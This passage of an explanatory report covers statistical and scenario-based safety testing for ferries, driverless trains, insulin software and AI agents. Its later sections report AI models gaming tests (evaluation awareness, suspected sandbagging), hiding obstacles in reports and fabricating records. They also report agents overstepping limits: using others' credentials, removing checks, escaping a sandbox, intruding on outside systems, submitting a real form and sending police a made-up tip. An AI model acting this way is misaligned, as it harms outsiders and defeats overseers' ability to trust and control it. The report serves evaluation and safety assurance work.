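Weighting by class doesn't work directly for scenarios from a search, which favours dangerous values within each class. Importance sampling corrects each run separately. Let p(x) be the probability density of scenario x in operation, and q(x) the density with which testers drew it. If Fᵢ is 1 when run i fails and 0 when it passes, the estimated failure rate from n runs is

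P̂ = (1/n) × [F₁ p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + Fₙ p(xₙ)/q(xₙ)]

A failure that testers drew a thousand times as often as it occurs in use therefore counts for a thousandth.

Suppose a long workboat and poor visibility occur together in one ferry crossing in 5,000, and testers use these conditions in half of their 1,000 runs. Each of those runs has a weight of 0.0002/0.5 = 0.0004. If 400 of them fail and all other runs pass, the estimated failure rate is 400 × 0.0004/1,000, or one failure in 6,250 crossings.

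The method can greatly reduce the number of simulation runs needed. With ordinary random draws, testers need about ten million runs to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 10 percent of that rate. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports accurate estimates of probabilities from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 100,000 with relatively small samples. These results come from numerical examples, and failure regions in a ship simulator may be harder to find.

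The estimate is wrong if testers never sample some region where the system fails, because the failures there count as zero. Testers cannot detect this omission from the results. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states that the sampling distribution must include the whole failure region.

Sampling a region too rarely is also a problem. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) explains that a poor match between the two distributions makes the weights highly variable and the estimate inaccurate. In the ferry example, the 500 runs under ordinary conditions each have a weight of about 2, so one failure among them would raise the estimate from 1 in 6,250 to about 1 in 460. Even with no failures, 500 passes are compatible with a failure rate of 0.6 percent in ordinary conditions, so the estimate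 of 1 in 6,250 isn't enough on its own to support a claim about all crossings.

Many searches don't provide q(x). For example, it is hard to calculate how likely an evolutionary search was to pick a particular scenario. Testers can still use such a search to find failures, then build a sampling distribution around them and draw a new set of scenarios from it. If they draw a tenth of the new set from the operational distribution instead, no weight can exceed 10, because q(x) is then at least a tenth of p(x).

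Testers should also report the uncertainty of the result. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guarantees for a finite number of runs. Such a guarantee accounts for error from random sampling, but not for a mistake in p(x), the assumed distribution of scenarios.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Both corrections assume that testers know every kind of encounter. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, gives an approximate probability that the next encounter will be of a new kind:

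probability of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of encounters

This is because an encounter picked at random from the records would be of a kind new to someone who had seen all the others only if that kind appears once. If 12 kinds each appear once in 4,000 recorded encounters, the chance of picking such an encounter is 12/4,000, or 0.3 percent.

The ferry's estimated failure rate in known encounters is 0.2 percent. Its total rate would be 0.5 percent if it failed in every unfamiliar encounter, and about 0.23 percent if it failed in a tenth of them. Testers can't tell from the records which figure is closer to the truth, but they can test how the ferry responds to objects deliberately left out of its training data.

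In the terms of ISO 21448, the 0.3 percent covers both safe and hazardous unknown scenarios. It does not measure how many kinds of scenario are missing or how much harm they could cause.

The estimate assumes that encounters are independent and that operation doesn't change. Records from May to September can't show how often the ferry will meet drifting ice in January. A single regatta could add forty encounters with an unfamiliar type of boat. The estimate would then be too low, because a type met forty times doesn't count as a kind seen once.

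The result also depends on how finely testers sort the encounters. Splitting "kayak" into single, double and inflatable kayaks would create more kinds that were seen only once, which would raise the estimate. Testers should therefore fix the categories before counting and base them on differences that could plausibly change the system's behaviour.

### A full calculation for driverless freight trains

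Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4*, did such a calculation, starting with individual detection errors and ending with an hourly rate. GoA 4 is the highest grade of rail automation, with no staff on the train. Driverless metros have run on closed tracks for decades, but the freight trains in this study would use ordinary lines, where people, animals and vehicles can get onto the rails.

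The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when an obstacle is present. Gleirscher and colleagues set the tolerable rate at 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once in ten million hours, partly because a freight train endangers fewer people than a passenger train.

The design has three modules, each with two cameras and two image-processing channels. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional software. A module reports an obstacle if either channel detects one, and the train brakes unless all three modules agree that the track is clear. An obstacle therefore goes unnoticed only if all six channels miss it.

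| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| One channel misses an obstacle | 0.04 |
| Both channels in a module miss it | 0.04² = 0.0016 |
| All three modules miss it | 0.0016³ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Obstacles or degraded images | 2 per 24 hours |
| Undetected obstacles | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour |

The result is almost 300 times better than the target. A single module would be far too unreliable. The paper gives the module's hazard rate as about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, although the rate calculated from the paper's own inputs is 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The discrepancy doesn't affect the result for three modules.

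The 4 percent figure and the rate of two events a day are assumptions. Gleirscher and colleagues noted that results published at the time suggested neither kind of channel could get its miss rate below 2 percent. They limited the analysis to 120 km/h because nobody had published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection on faster trains.

The weakest assumption is that the channels miss obstacles independently. Suppose one obstacle in 1,000, such as a dark object in a tunnel entrance, is invisible to all six. The hazard rate would then be at least 2/24 × 0.001, or 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than 800 times the target. To meet the target, no more than about one obstacle in 830,000 can go undetected by all six channels.

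Gleirscher and colleagues propose checking independence by identifying the pixels that determined each channel's output and applying a chi-squared test. This could reveal that two channels rely on the same features. But two channels can rely on different pixels and still both fail on a hard image, so counting joint misses would be more direct. By the rule of three, supporting a limit of one joint miss per 830,000 obstacle images would take about 2.5 million such images without a joint miss.

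They also propose a test for unknown obstacles, based on the coupon collector's problem of how many random coupons someone must draw to complete a set. The coupons are classes of images that the network processes similarly. Testers draw images until they have covered every known class many times over. They then suppose that one more class exists, with a chosen probability of being drawn, and continue until they would almost certainly have drawn it. If it doesn't appear, they conclude that the set is complete. However, this rules out only classes at least as common as the supposed one, and only for obstacles that occur in their image database.

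### From the calculation to trains on the track

*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) developed the testing method further. It used fictitious inputs because there was no public data set of real railway obstacles. With 10 types of obstacle, at most two on the track at once, and three image classes for each combination, there were 165 classes of missed obstacles and 165 of false alarms.

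Assuming a 2 percent rate for each kind of error, covering every class takes 52,617 images on average. To leave a margin, the test plan uses five samples of 90,000 images each, or 450,000 in total. If the true miss rate is 2 percent and the samples differ only by chance, the 99.9 percent upper confidence limit on the miss rate is about 2.15 percent.

That is precise enough for the miss rate of one channel, but not for the rate of joint misses. About half of the images would contain obstacles, and 225,000 obstacle images without a joint miss would support an upper limit of only one in 75,000 on the joint miss rate. Peleska and colleagues considered low-speed freight trains certifiable, but judged that nobody could yet provide trustworthy assurance for driverless high-speed passenger trains.

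A later German project, safe.trAIn, built an example safety case for obstacle detection on a driverless regional train. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes the argument, which is based on 22 concerns about AI, such as inaccurate labels and lack of robustness, rather than on a calculated hazard rate. Developers must provide evidence that they have dealt with each relevant concern. Experts often have to set the thresholds for this evidence by judgement, because nobody can determine exactly how a concern affects the safety of the whole train.

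The project couldn't show that it had dealt with the gap between synthetic and real images or with unreliable behaviour in corner cases. It didn't address uncertainty in the model's outputs or apply methods for detecting changes in operational data. These shortcomings also affect the freight-train calculation, since each could make several channels fail together.

Driverless trains have reached open tracks in trials. Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* reports that the AutomatedTrain project showed that driverless trips to and from parking tracks are technically feasible. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German rail digitalisation programme, the project covers trips without passengers at no more than 40 km/h.

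Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026) describes a separate trial in which a train completed a full day of GoA 4 operation after initial debugging, with a safety driver on board. Such trials show that the functions work together, but even 24 hours without a dangerous failure would only support a claim that such failures occur at most once every eight hours on average.

### Where scenario evidence sits in a safety case

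A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. It starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. A much-reduced version for the ferry might look like this:

- The ferry is safe enough to cross between the two piers without a crew.
  - Known kinds of encounter rarely lead to harm.
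    - The ferry fails in fewer than 0.7 percent of encounters. *Evidence: 3,000 scenario runs and a year of traffic records.*
    - Simulated results hold on the water. *Evidence: the same scenarios repeated with the real ferry.*
    - The test oracle gives correct verdicts. *Evidence: planted faults and a review by navigators.*
    - Few failures end in a collision. *Evidence: simulations that continue after the failure.*
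  - Unfamiliar encounters rarely lead to harm. *Evidence: the Good–Turing estimate and tests with unfamiliar objects.*
  - Broken parts lead to a safe stop. *Evidence: tests with disabled sensors and engines.*
  - The ferry doesn't sail outside its ODD. *Evidence: tests of the visibility sensor and the operator's rules for cancelling crossings.*

The 3,000 runs directly support only one of these claims. If the simulator is wrong, the runs lose their value however many there are.

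Doubts about supporting claims also add up to greater doubt about the overall claim. If a reviewer is 95 percent sure of each of the four claims about known encounters, and the doubts are unrelated, the reviewer can be only 81 percent sure that all four hold. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) uses "assurance claim points" to keep track of such doubts. Each point marks a link between a claim and its evidence, where the developer attaches a separate argument that the evidence is sufficient and trustworthy.

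Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases, also bases confidence in the main claim on confidence in the evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) explains that the method uses "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false. For the claim about the ferry's failure rate, one defeater would be that the traffic records leave out boats without transmitters. The developer has to answer it with new evidence or weaken the claim.

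Tests can't settle what "safe enough" means. With the earlier figures of four encounters an hour and one collision per 500 failures, a 0.7 percent limit on the failure rate allows one collision in about 18,000 hours, which a port authority might well reject. The authority could set a fixed rate, as in the freight-train assessment, or compare the system with people. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) discusses comparing them on how often drivers make errors and how far away they detect obstacles.

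Developers may have to keep reducing risk even after meeting the target. Hodge and colleagues refer to the principle of making risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires reductions until a further one would cost far more than it is worth. A safety case may also have to cover more than collisions. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), from the University of York, considers safety alongside other ethical issues such as privacy and equity.

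### Burton's account of the remaining uncertainty

A 95 percent confidence limit accounts only for the chance that the testers drew an unusually easy sample, not for possible errors in the classes, weights, simulator or oracle.

Simon Burton of the University of York addressed this wider uncertainty in a November 2026 talk, outlined in the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety Assurance for AI Systems*. He argues that established standards such as ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aircraft software assume that engineers can specify behaviour explicitly and check the system against the specification. Machine learning in an open environment leaves three gaps: high-level safety goals are hard to translate into requirements for a trained component, nobody has quantified the uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge, and statistical testing doesn't scale.

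Burton proposes four ways to narrow these gaps. Applied to the ferry, they might mean the following:

- Make claims that fit the context. Developers would translate "don't hit kayaks" into the distance at which the detector must find a kayak in this harbour.
- Describe causes as well as conditions. An ODD lists rain and low sun, while a causal model would also show that glare on wet surfaces hides pale hulls.
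- Look for reasons to doubt the evidence. Someone other than the developer would try to find defeaters.
- Keep the argument up to date. The operator would monitor the ferry and revise the safety case when conditions change.

In earlier work, Burton and Herd called doubt about whether a safety claim holds "assurance uncertainty". *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) restates it as a residual risk that engineers can reduce but never eliminate, because the system operates in an open world. The developer therefore has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the operator has to keep watching for signs that it isn't.

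Burton's proposals are a programme for safety engineering and don't yield a number to add to the ferry's failure rate.

### What to rerun after a change

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) suggests reducing residual risk by training systems on the rare failures that tests reveal. But retraining changes behaviour throughout the network, so rerunning only the failed scenarios isn't enough.

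Suppose retraining fixes 20 of the ferry's 30 failures in poor visibility but causes 8 new ones with motor vessels in good visibility. The ferry now fails 20 of 3,000 tests instead of 32, so the suite's failure rate drops from 1.07 to 0.67 percent. But the weighted estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.66 percent because the new failures are in the most common class, so a developer who looked only at the pass rate would release a worse ferry.

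Changing the site can have a similar effect even if the software stays the same. If another harbour has the same three classes of encounter in shares of 40, 40 and 20 percent, the original ferry's estimated failure rate there is 0.68 percent. Testers can calculate this without new runs if encounters within each class resemble those in the first harbour.

| Change | What to redo | What may carry over |
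|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | All scenarios that involve detection, plus fresh ones it didn't train on | Traffic weights, oracle, model of the ferry's motion |
| New harbour | Weights, Good–Turing estimate, comparison with the ODD, tests with local backgrounds and new kinds of encounter | Results for encounters that are truly alike |
| New camera | Sensor validation and all scenarios that involve detection | Traffic weights, oracle |
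| New traffic rule | Requirements and verdicts, then new runs if the software changes | Old logs, if they contain the quantities needed to judge them |
| New simulator version | A sample of old runs, and all affected runs if results differ | Results from the water |

Some changes happen without anyone deciding on them, so operators need to monitor the assumptions as well as the ferry. If the Good–Turing estimate is 0.3 percent, about 3 of the next 1,000 encounters should be of new kinds. Fifteen would suggest that traffic has changed or that the original records weren't representative. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) treats confidence in a safety argument as something to update during operation.

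### Signs of a weak argument

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, considers a safety argument valid if evidence supports every claim and the evidence itself is sound. A reviewer can often find problems with either before checking any calculations in detail:

- The summary gives a pass rate but doesn't explain how testers chose the scenarios. Ask for the results by class and the source of the weights.
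- "No failures" appears without a number of runs or an upper limit. Sixty passes and 60,000 passes would both fit that description.
- A very small probability comes from multiplying larger ones. Ask how many joint failures the testers looked for, and recalculate the result with one shared cause.
- The final figure is more precise than its inputs. Two digits after the decimal point mean little if someone guessed how often obstacles occur.
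- The scenarios that exposed failures return as passes after the developers trained the system on them, and the report includes no fresh ones.
- Version numbers don't match. The tests may describe last year's detector, or a simulator that nobody has compared with the current ferry.
- The developers narrowed the ODD after a failure, but no sensor or person can detect the excluded condition in time.
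- The safety case contains no unresolved doubts. The safe.trAIn project named the concerns it couldn't settle, which makes its argument easier to trust than one that reports success on every point.
- Nobody has said what result would stop the system from operating. Ask for the limit, who checks it, and how quickly that person can take the ferry out of service.

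## Testing medical software and AI agents with scenarios

Faulty software in an insulin pump can kill the user, and an AI agent that manages hospital appointments can cancel the wrong person's operation. Testers can't describe the situations these systems face with the speeds, distances and weather used in driving scenarios, so they have to find other parameters. For systems that work in natural language, they also need a different kind of simulator and test oracle.

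### What replaces speed, distance and weather

When ships meet, the distance between them is the safety margin, their speed determines how fast it shrinks, and bad weather hides information the system needs. Medicine has counterparts to all three. For people with type 1 diabetes, who make almost no insulin of their own, the margin is the gap between their blood glucose and a dangerously low level. Meals, exercise and insulin doses change that gap within minutes or hours, and an inaccurate sensor can hide the true glucose level.

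An agent's margin is harder to express as a number. One possible measure is the number of steps or human approvals between the agent and an irreversible action. An agent that can delete records has a smaller margin than one that can only draft a request. For an agent, the equivalent of fog is missing or out-of-date information.

The table gives an invented parameter list for one task of each kind.

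| Task | Parameter | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing insulin at dinner | Insulin sensitivity, compared with the patient's average | 50–200% | 100% |
| | Carbohydrate eaten | 20–120 g | 60 g |
| | Carbohydrate the patient reports | 50–150% of the true amount | 75 g |
| | Exercise after the meal | 0–90 minutes | none |
| | Gap in sensor readings | 0–60 minutes | 20 minutes |
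| Moving a hospital appointment | Who is writing | patient, authorised relative, stranger | authorised relative |
| | Records that match the name | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 |
| | Symptom mentioned in passing | none, mild, urgent | urgent |
| | Calendar's response | correct, out of date, error | out of date |
| | What the agent may change | nothing, one appointment, whole calendar | whole calendar |
| | Misleading instructions in a document it reads | absent, present | absent |

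Suppose the diabetic patient needs one unit of insulin per 10 grams of carbohydrate, and each unit lowers blood glucose by 40 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Reporting 15 grams too much leads to 1.5 extra units, which lower glucose by another 60 mg/dL. If the right dose would have left the patient at 120, the level now falls towards 60, and doctors count anything below 70 as low. The software can still cut the background supply of insulin, but it detects the fall later because of the gap in sensor readings.

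The agent's six parameters are all categorical and have 486 combinations, which a pairwise design reduces to about a dozen tests. However, setting all six values doesn't fully specify the scenario, because the relative can mention the patient's chest pain in many ways. A concrete scenario for an agent therefore has to include a copy of the initial records and either the exact messages or the model and settings that generate them.

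### Virtual patients for insulin pumps

The best precedent for simulation in medicine is a simulator of type 1 diabetes from the University of Virginia and the University of Padova. In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted it in place of animal trials for algorithms that control insulin. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes its 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children.

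A set of differential equations represents each patient's body. The central one keeps account of the glucose in the blood:

change in blood glucose = production by the liver + absorption from food − use by organs that don't need insulin − loss in urine − net flow into other tissues

Insulin reduces the first term and makes the other tissues use more glucose. Further equations model how food moves through the gut and how insulin passes from under the skin into the blood. A virtual patient is one set of values for all the parameters in these equations. The developers drew the values from a joint distribution, as aviation engineers do in encounter models.

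During a test, the control algorithm receives a simulated sensor reading every few minutes and sets a dose. A simulated pump delivers it, and the equations calculate the next reading. The oracle is simpler than in most AI testing because doctors have agreed on numerical targets. For most adults, glucose should be between 70 and 180 mg/dL for more than 70 percent of the time and below 54 mg/dL for less than 1 percent, or about 14 minutes a day.

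Testers should apply such limits to each virtual patient. If glucose never falls below 54 mg/dL in 99 of 100 patients but stays below it for 20 hours of the day in the other, the average time below that level is 0.83 percent. This meets the target, although that one patient would probably die.

The FDA accepted simulation only as a replacement for animal testing, so developers still had to test their algorithms on people. The early version of the simulator kept each patient's insulin sensitivity constant through the day, whereas real patients often need more insulin at breakfast than at dinner. A version published in 2018 added this variation. Between the two versions, Visentin and colleagues compared the virtual adults with 96 glucose curves recorded after meals from 24 real patients, a kind of validation that ship simulators also need.

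Researchers still use the simulator, and machine-learning groups often train insulin controllers on simglucose, an open-source copy of the 2008 version with 30 virtual patients. Thirty patients are too few for both training and testing, because a controller can adapt to those particular patients, much as ship software can adapt to a fixed set of encounters. The equations also leave out events such as an infection or a blocked tube unless a researcher adds them.

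### Conversations graded by physicians' criteria

Tests of medical chatbots use written conversations because no equations predict what users will type. The best-known set is *HealthBench*, which Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 grading criteria written by 262 physicians who, between them, had practised in 60 countries. Language models wrote many of the conversations to the physicians' specifications.

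In HealthBench, the tested model reads a conversation and writes the next reply. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, and a second model decides which criteria the reply meets. The score is the sum of the points earned divided by the largest possible sum. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 60 percent and the older GPT-4o scored 32 percent. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, the best result rose from 32 percent in May 2025 to 46 percent for GPT-5 that August. OpenAI still used HealthBench in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It corrected the card's published values on 22 September, so anyone who quotes a score should also record the document's version.

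A percentage score of this kind is a poor measure of danger. For example, a reply to a patient who describes chest pain might earn 10 points for advising an emergency call, 6 for explaining the possible causes and 4 for plain language. A clear and informative reply that never mentions the emergency call would score 50 percent, the same as a reply that earns points only for advising the call. A safety test should therefore make the emergency advice a separate pass criterion that no other points can offset.

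When Arora and colleagues used the lowest-scoring of 16 replies to each conversation instead of the average, o3's score fell by about a third. The variation between replies matters as much as the average because a patient receives only one reply.

The conversation is also fixed, which is a deeper limitation. The test ends with the model's reply, so a confusing question from the model can't lead the patient to leave out a symptom. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) studied such interactions in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, giving ten medical scenarios written by doctors to 1,298 people in Britain. The language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than a control group without them. The models tested are now old, but the gap arose partly because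 people left information out of their messages, and a more knowledgeable model won't necessarily ask for it.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with simulated users, who did better than the real participants and predicted their results poorly. Developers who test with simulated patients therefore need to compare them with real ones, just as ferry testers compare simulated kayakers with recordings.

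### Simulated users and simulated tools

Testing an AI agent requires a scenario that responds to it, because each action changes what the agent sees next. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Petri, an open-source system for this kind of testing, in October 2025 and a second version in 2026.

A tester starts with a seed instruction, a few sentences that correspond to a functional scenario. For the appointment agent it might read: "A relative asks to move an operation. Two patients have the same name. See whether the agent checks which one is meant." A language model called the auditor plays the relative. It also simulates the responses of the calendar and the patient database, so no real record is at risk. The agent under test writes messages and calls these tools as if they were real. A third model, the judge, reads the whole transcript and scores it for several kinds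 of misconduct, such as deception.

The first release came with 111 seed instructions, and Anthropic tried it on 14 models. Testers can learn a lot by varying a single element of a scenario. In one early experiment, agents found evidence of wrongdoing in a fictional company and could report it to outsiders. Some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. An agent that reacts the same way to sugar as to poison is probably responding to the style of the story.

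Because the auditor can vary how it carries out a seed instruction, two runs of the same instruction can become different concrete scenarios, and a change in the score may come from the auditor. To evaluate the second version of Petri, Anthropic ran it on ten target models with two different auditors and had three models judge every transcript. With this design, testers can check whether a ranking stays the same when the auditor or judge changes.

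OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* instead describes tests that start from real work. A new model continues past conversations, with identifying details removed, from the same point as the original model. If the new model calls a tool in a way the original didn't, another language model generates the tool's response from a snapshot of the files and the recorded calls. The mix of situations in these tests is closer to that in real use than in tests built from seed instructions, which reflect what a tester worried about.

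To find rare failures, OpenAI uses auditor agents that change the task, observe the model's response and adapt their next attempt. Ship testing uses the same search loop but varies coordinates instead of text. The auditors found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked them, and made up replacement records without telling the user. After staff validate a finding, they turn it into a fixed test for later models. OpenAI doesn't report how many failures the auditors found, and a count wouldn't give a failure rate because this kind of search seeks out failures.

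### How reliable is a model as judge?

Testers use models as judges because people can't read 100,000 transcripts, and because the oracle problem is severe when many different replies are acceptable. HealthBench's judge had an agreement score of 0.71 on a sample of criteria that physicians had also graded, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. Physicians agreed with each other about as well, so the judge is a reasonable substitute for a single physician. However, physicians disagreed often enough that small differences between two models' scores mean little.

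Even a good judge distorts the rate of rare failures. Suppose an agent fails 20 of 1,000 runs. The judge catches 90 percent of the failures, or 18, and wrongly flags 5 percent of the 980 good runs, or 49. The report then lists 67 failures, more than three times the true number, and most of them are false alarms. Testers who know both error rates can correct the total:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate) = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

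Testers can measure the judges' error rates by having people grade a random sample of transcripts from the same scenarios. Adding more judges helps less than it seems to, because models trained on similar text can share a blind spot, as the six camera channels on the freight train might.

When a task leaves a record that can be checked, an ordinary program can do part of the grading. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench, published in 2024, compares the database at the end of a conversation with the expected result. This catches an agent that wrongly cancels an operation, without anyone interpreting the text. It would miss an agent that showed the caller a stranger's medical record before moving the right appointment, so testers should also check the log of tool calls.

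### Can a general-purpose model have an ODD?

All these scenarios assume some idea of where the system will operate. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), published by the security company Trail of Bits, was an early proposal for defining this for general AI. Khlaaf observed that most audits examine general properties of a model without stating its operating conditions. For a model with thousands of uses, this makes the risks too numerous to assess. Aviation authorities, by contrast, certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general.

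The proposed ODD has five categories. For the appointment agent, they might contain the following:

- *Application*: hospital administration, without medical advice.
- *Users and others affected*: patients, relatives, and a receptionist who approves cancellations.
- *Vectors*, the routes by which harm can arise or spread: incoming messages, attached letters, the connection to the calendar.
- *Protected characteristics*: age, disability and language, among others.
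- *Assets*: patient records, staff time, the hospital's computers.

Khlaaf uses the categories to find hazards, then rates each hazard by its probability and severity. The categories work well for prompting questions. For example, a team considering "language" will ask what happens when a patient writes in Polish. But the team can test this category only after listing the languages in which the agent must work, and the taxonomy contains no ranges, dependencies or measure of coverage.

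Khlaaf proposes a separate assessment for each intended use of a model, and Stettinger and colleagues likewise tie an ODD to a stated purpose. Assessments can then have a bounded domain even though a general-purpose model accepts almost any request. The hospital needs to assess the model only for the uses it intends.

This answer holds for the appointment agent, but patients won't know what its operational design domain (ODD) excludes. Some will describe chest pain to an agent that only handles bookings, so the tests also have to check that the agent detects this and passes the patient on to a person.

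An agent may also leave its ODD by its own actions, for example by obtaining a password to a system outside it. A written limit therefore does little unless permissions enforce it. If the agent should never touch the calendars of other departments, its account shouldn't be able to open them, and testers should try to make it open one.

Operational design domains (ODDs) work much less well for a chatbot that the public may use for anything. Writing ODDs for the twenty most common uses and testing those is worthwhile, but nobody can define the limits of the remaining uses. Developers also decide to release a model before most of its deployments exist, though they can assess at least their own deployment beforehand. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses harm from the company's internal use separately from harm through customers.

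### Models that recognise a test

A ferry's collision-avoidance software responds the same way to a real kayak and a simulated one if its inputs are the same. A language model, however, may detect from small inconsistencies that it is in a test, which developers call evaluation awareness, and act differently as a result. This breaks the assumption that behaviour in a scenario predicts behaviour in use.

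OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the testing report released with the model in November 2026, says the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes this passage and the finding that the new model did about as well as the old one on most alignment tests but more often failed to mention known obstacles when it reported on its work. If the new model recognises more tests, its similar scores are weaker evidence of alignment than the old model's were.

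Mowshowitz goes further and suspects that the model held back on some tests of dangerous biological knowledge. Its results fell slightly in OpenAI's own tests, while one outside group found large improvements. Holding back could explain the difference, but so could different tasks, and the quoted parts of the system card don't show which explanation is right.

Recognizing a test can make an AI model behave better or worse than it otherwise would. Evidence for the more intuitive effect, better behavior, came in 2025 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which remarked on being tested, or refused to continue, in about 13 percent of one set of automated test conversations. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with artificial situations, the model misbehaved more in some cases. It still did at least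 as well as earlier Claude models, so recognition accounted for only part of its good results.

OpenAI found the opposite when it compared tests with real use. Models that often reasoned about how they would be graded complied with warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. This may be because models that take an obstacle to be part of a puzzle treat bypassing it as harmless. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in production, so the tests could still rank models even though the failure rates they measured didn't match those in production.

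The average failure rate isn't enough if a model recognises some scenarios as tests. Suppose it recognises 40 percent of them and fails 1 percent of those, but fails 5 percent of the rest. The measured failure rate would be 3.4 percent, while the rate in use would be nearer 5 percent. Testers could correct for this by using only the unrecognised scenarios, but they may not know which those are, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledges its measures of recognition are imperfect and its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

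More realistic scenarios make models less likely to recognize that they are being tested. Anthropic reduced this recognition in Petri both by rewriting implausible seed instructions and by adding a classifier that checks realism. Neither measure is a lasting solution because, as OpenAI notes, newer models may recognize an environment as artificial even if earlier models did not.

Anthropic's August report, which resembles a safety case, shows the consequences for a safety argument most clearly. It claims that severe, undetected misalignment across many situations is very unlikely. One of the four supporting arguments relies on the company's assessment of its models' behaviour. That argument is weaker if the models knew when they were being assessed, which the report lists as a limitation.

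METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

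Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing. Their reasoning still implies a problem for anyone who relies on scenario results. The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited stops holding as models improve. Behavioural tests would then have to replace it, but better models recognise such tests more often.

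### Tests that reach real systems

Connecting a test to the real world is the surest way to make it realistic. In 2026, several tests connected in this way, some by accident, harmed outsiders.

Two of the cases involved cybersecurity tests of Claude models with the usual safeguards turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests built by an outside partner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). A third report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers milder cases, mostly in ordinary tasks. CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety* describes an incident at OpenAI.

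| Test | How the agent reached real systems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four cybersecurity tests by a partner of Anthropic | A configuration mistake left the internet open | Unauthorised access to other organisations' systems |
| AISI's cybersecurity test | AISI had allowed internet access on purpose | Unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs |
| Anthropic's other evaluations and internal use | The tasks involved live websites | Real forms submitted and restrictions bypassed, with minimal impact |
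| OpenAI's test in July | The agents broke out of a secure environment | Intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face |

The model overstepped in nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 10 to 36 percent. This rate applies to one difficult challenge with safeguards off, so it doesn't estimate how often the model oversteps in ordinary use. But the behaviour recurred across runs, so a few more precautions in one run would not have eliminated it.

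The October report is more instructive for people who test everyday agents, because nobody had asked for anything resembling an attack. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several cases. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load or the model closed it, and the model submitted the real form. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model sent the police a made-up tip.

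The instructions for that task prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. "Randomly chosen web pages" is an unbounded ODD, and it was bound to eventually include a page where a click had consequences. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it did no direct harm. But Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it on 18 July.

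Searching the logs afterwards is a poor substitute for a barrier. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. A wider scan covered 481 million transcripts, and a model reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The model found no other case as serious, but this result depends on how well it recognises such cases.

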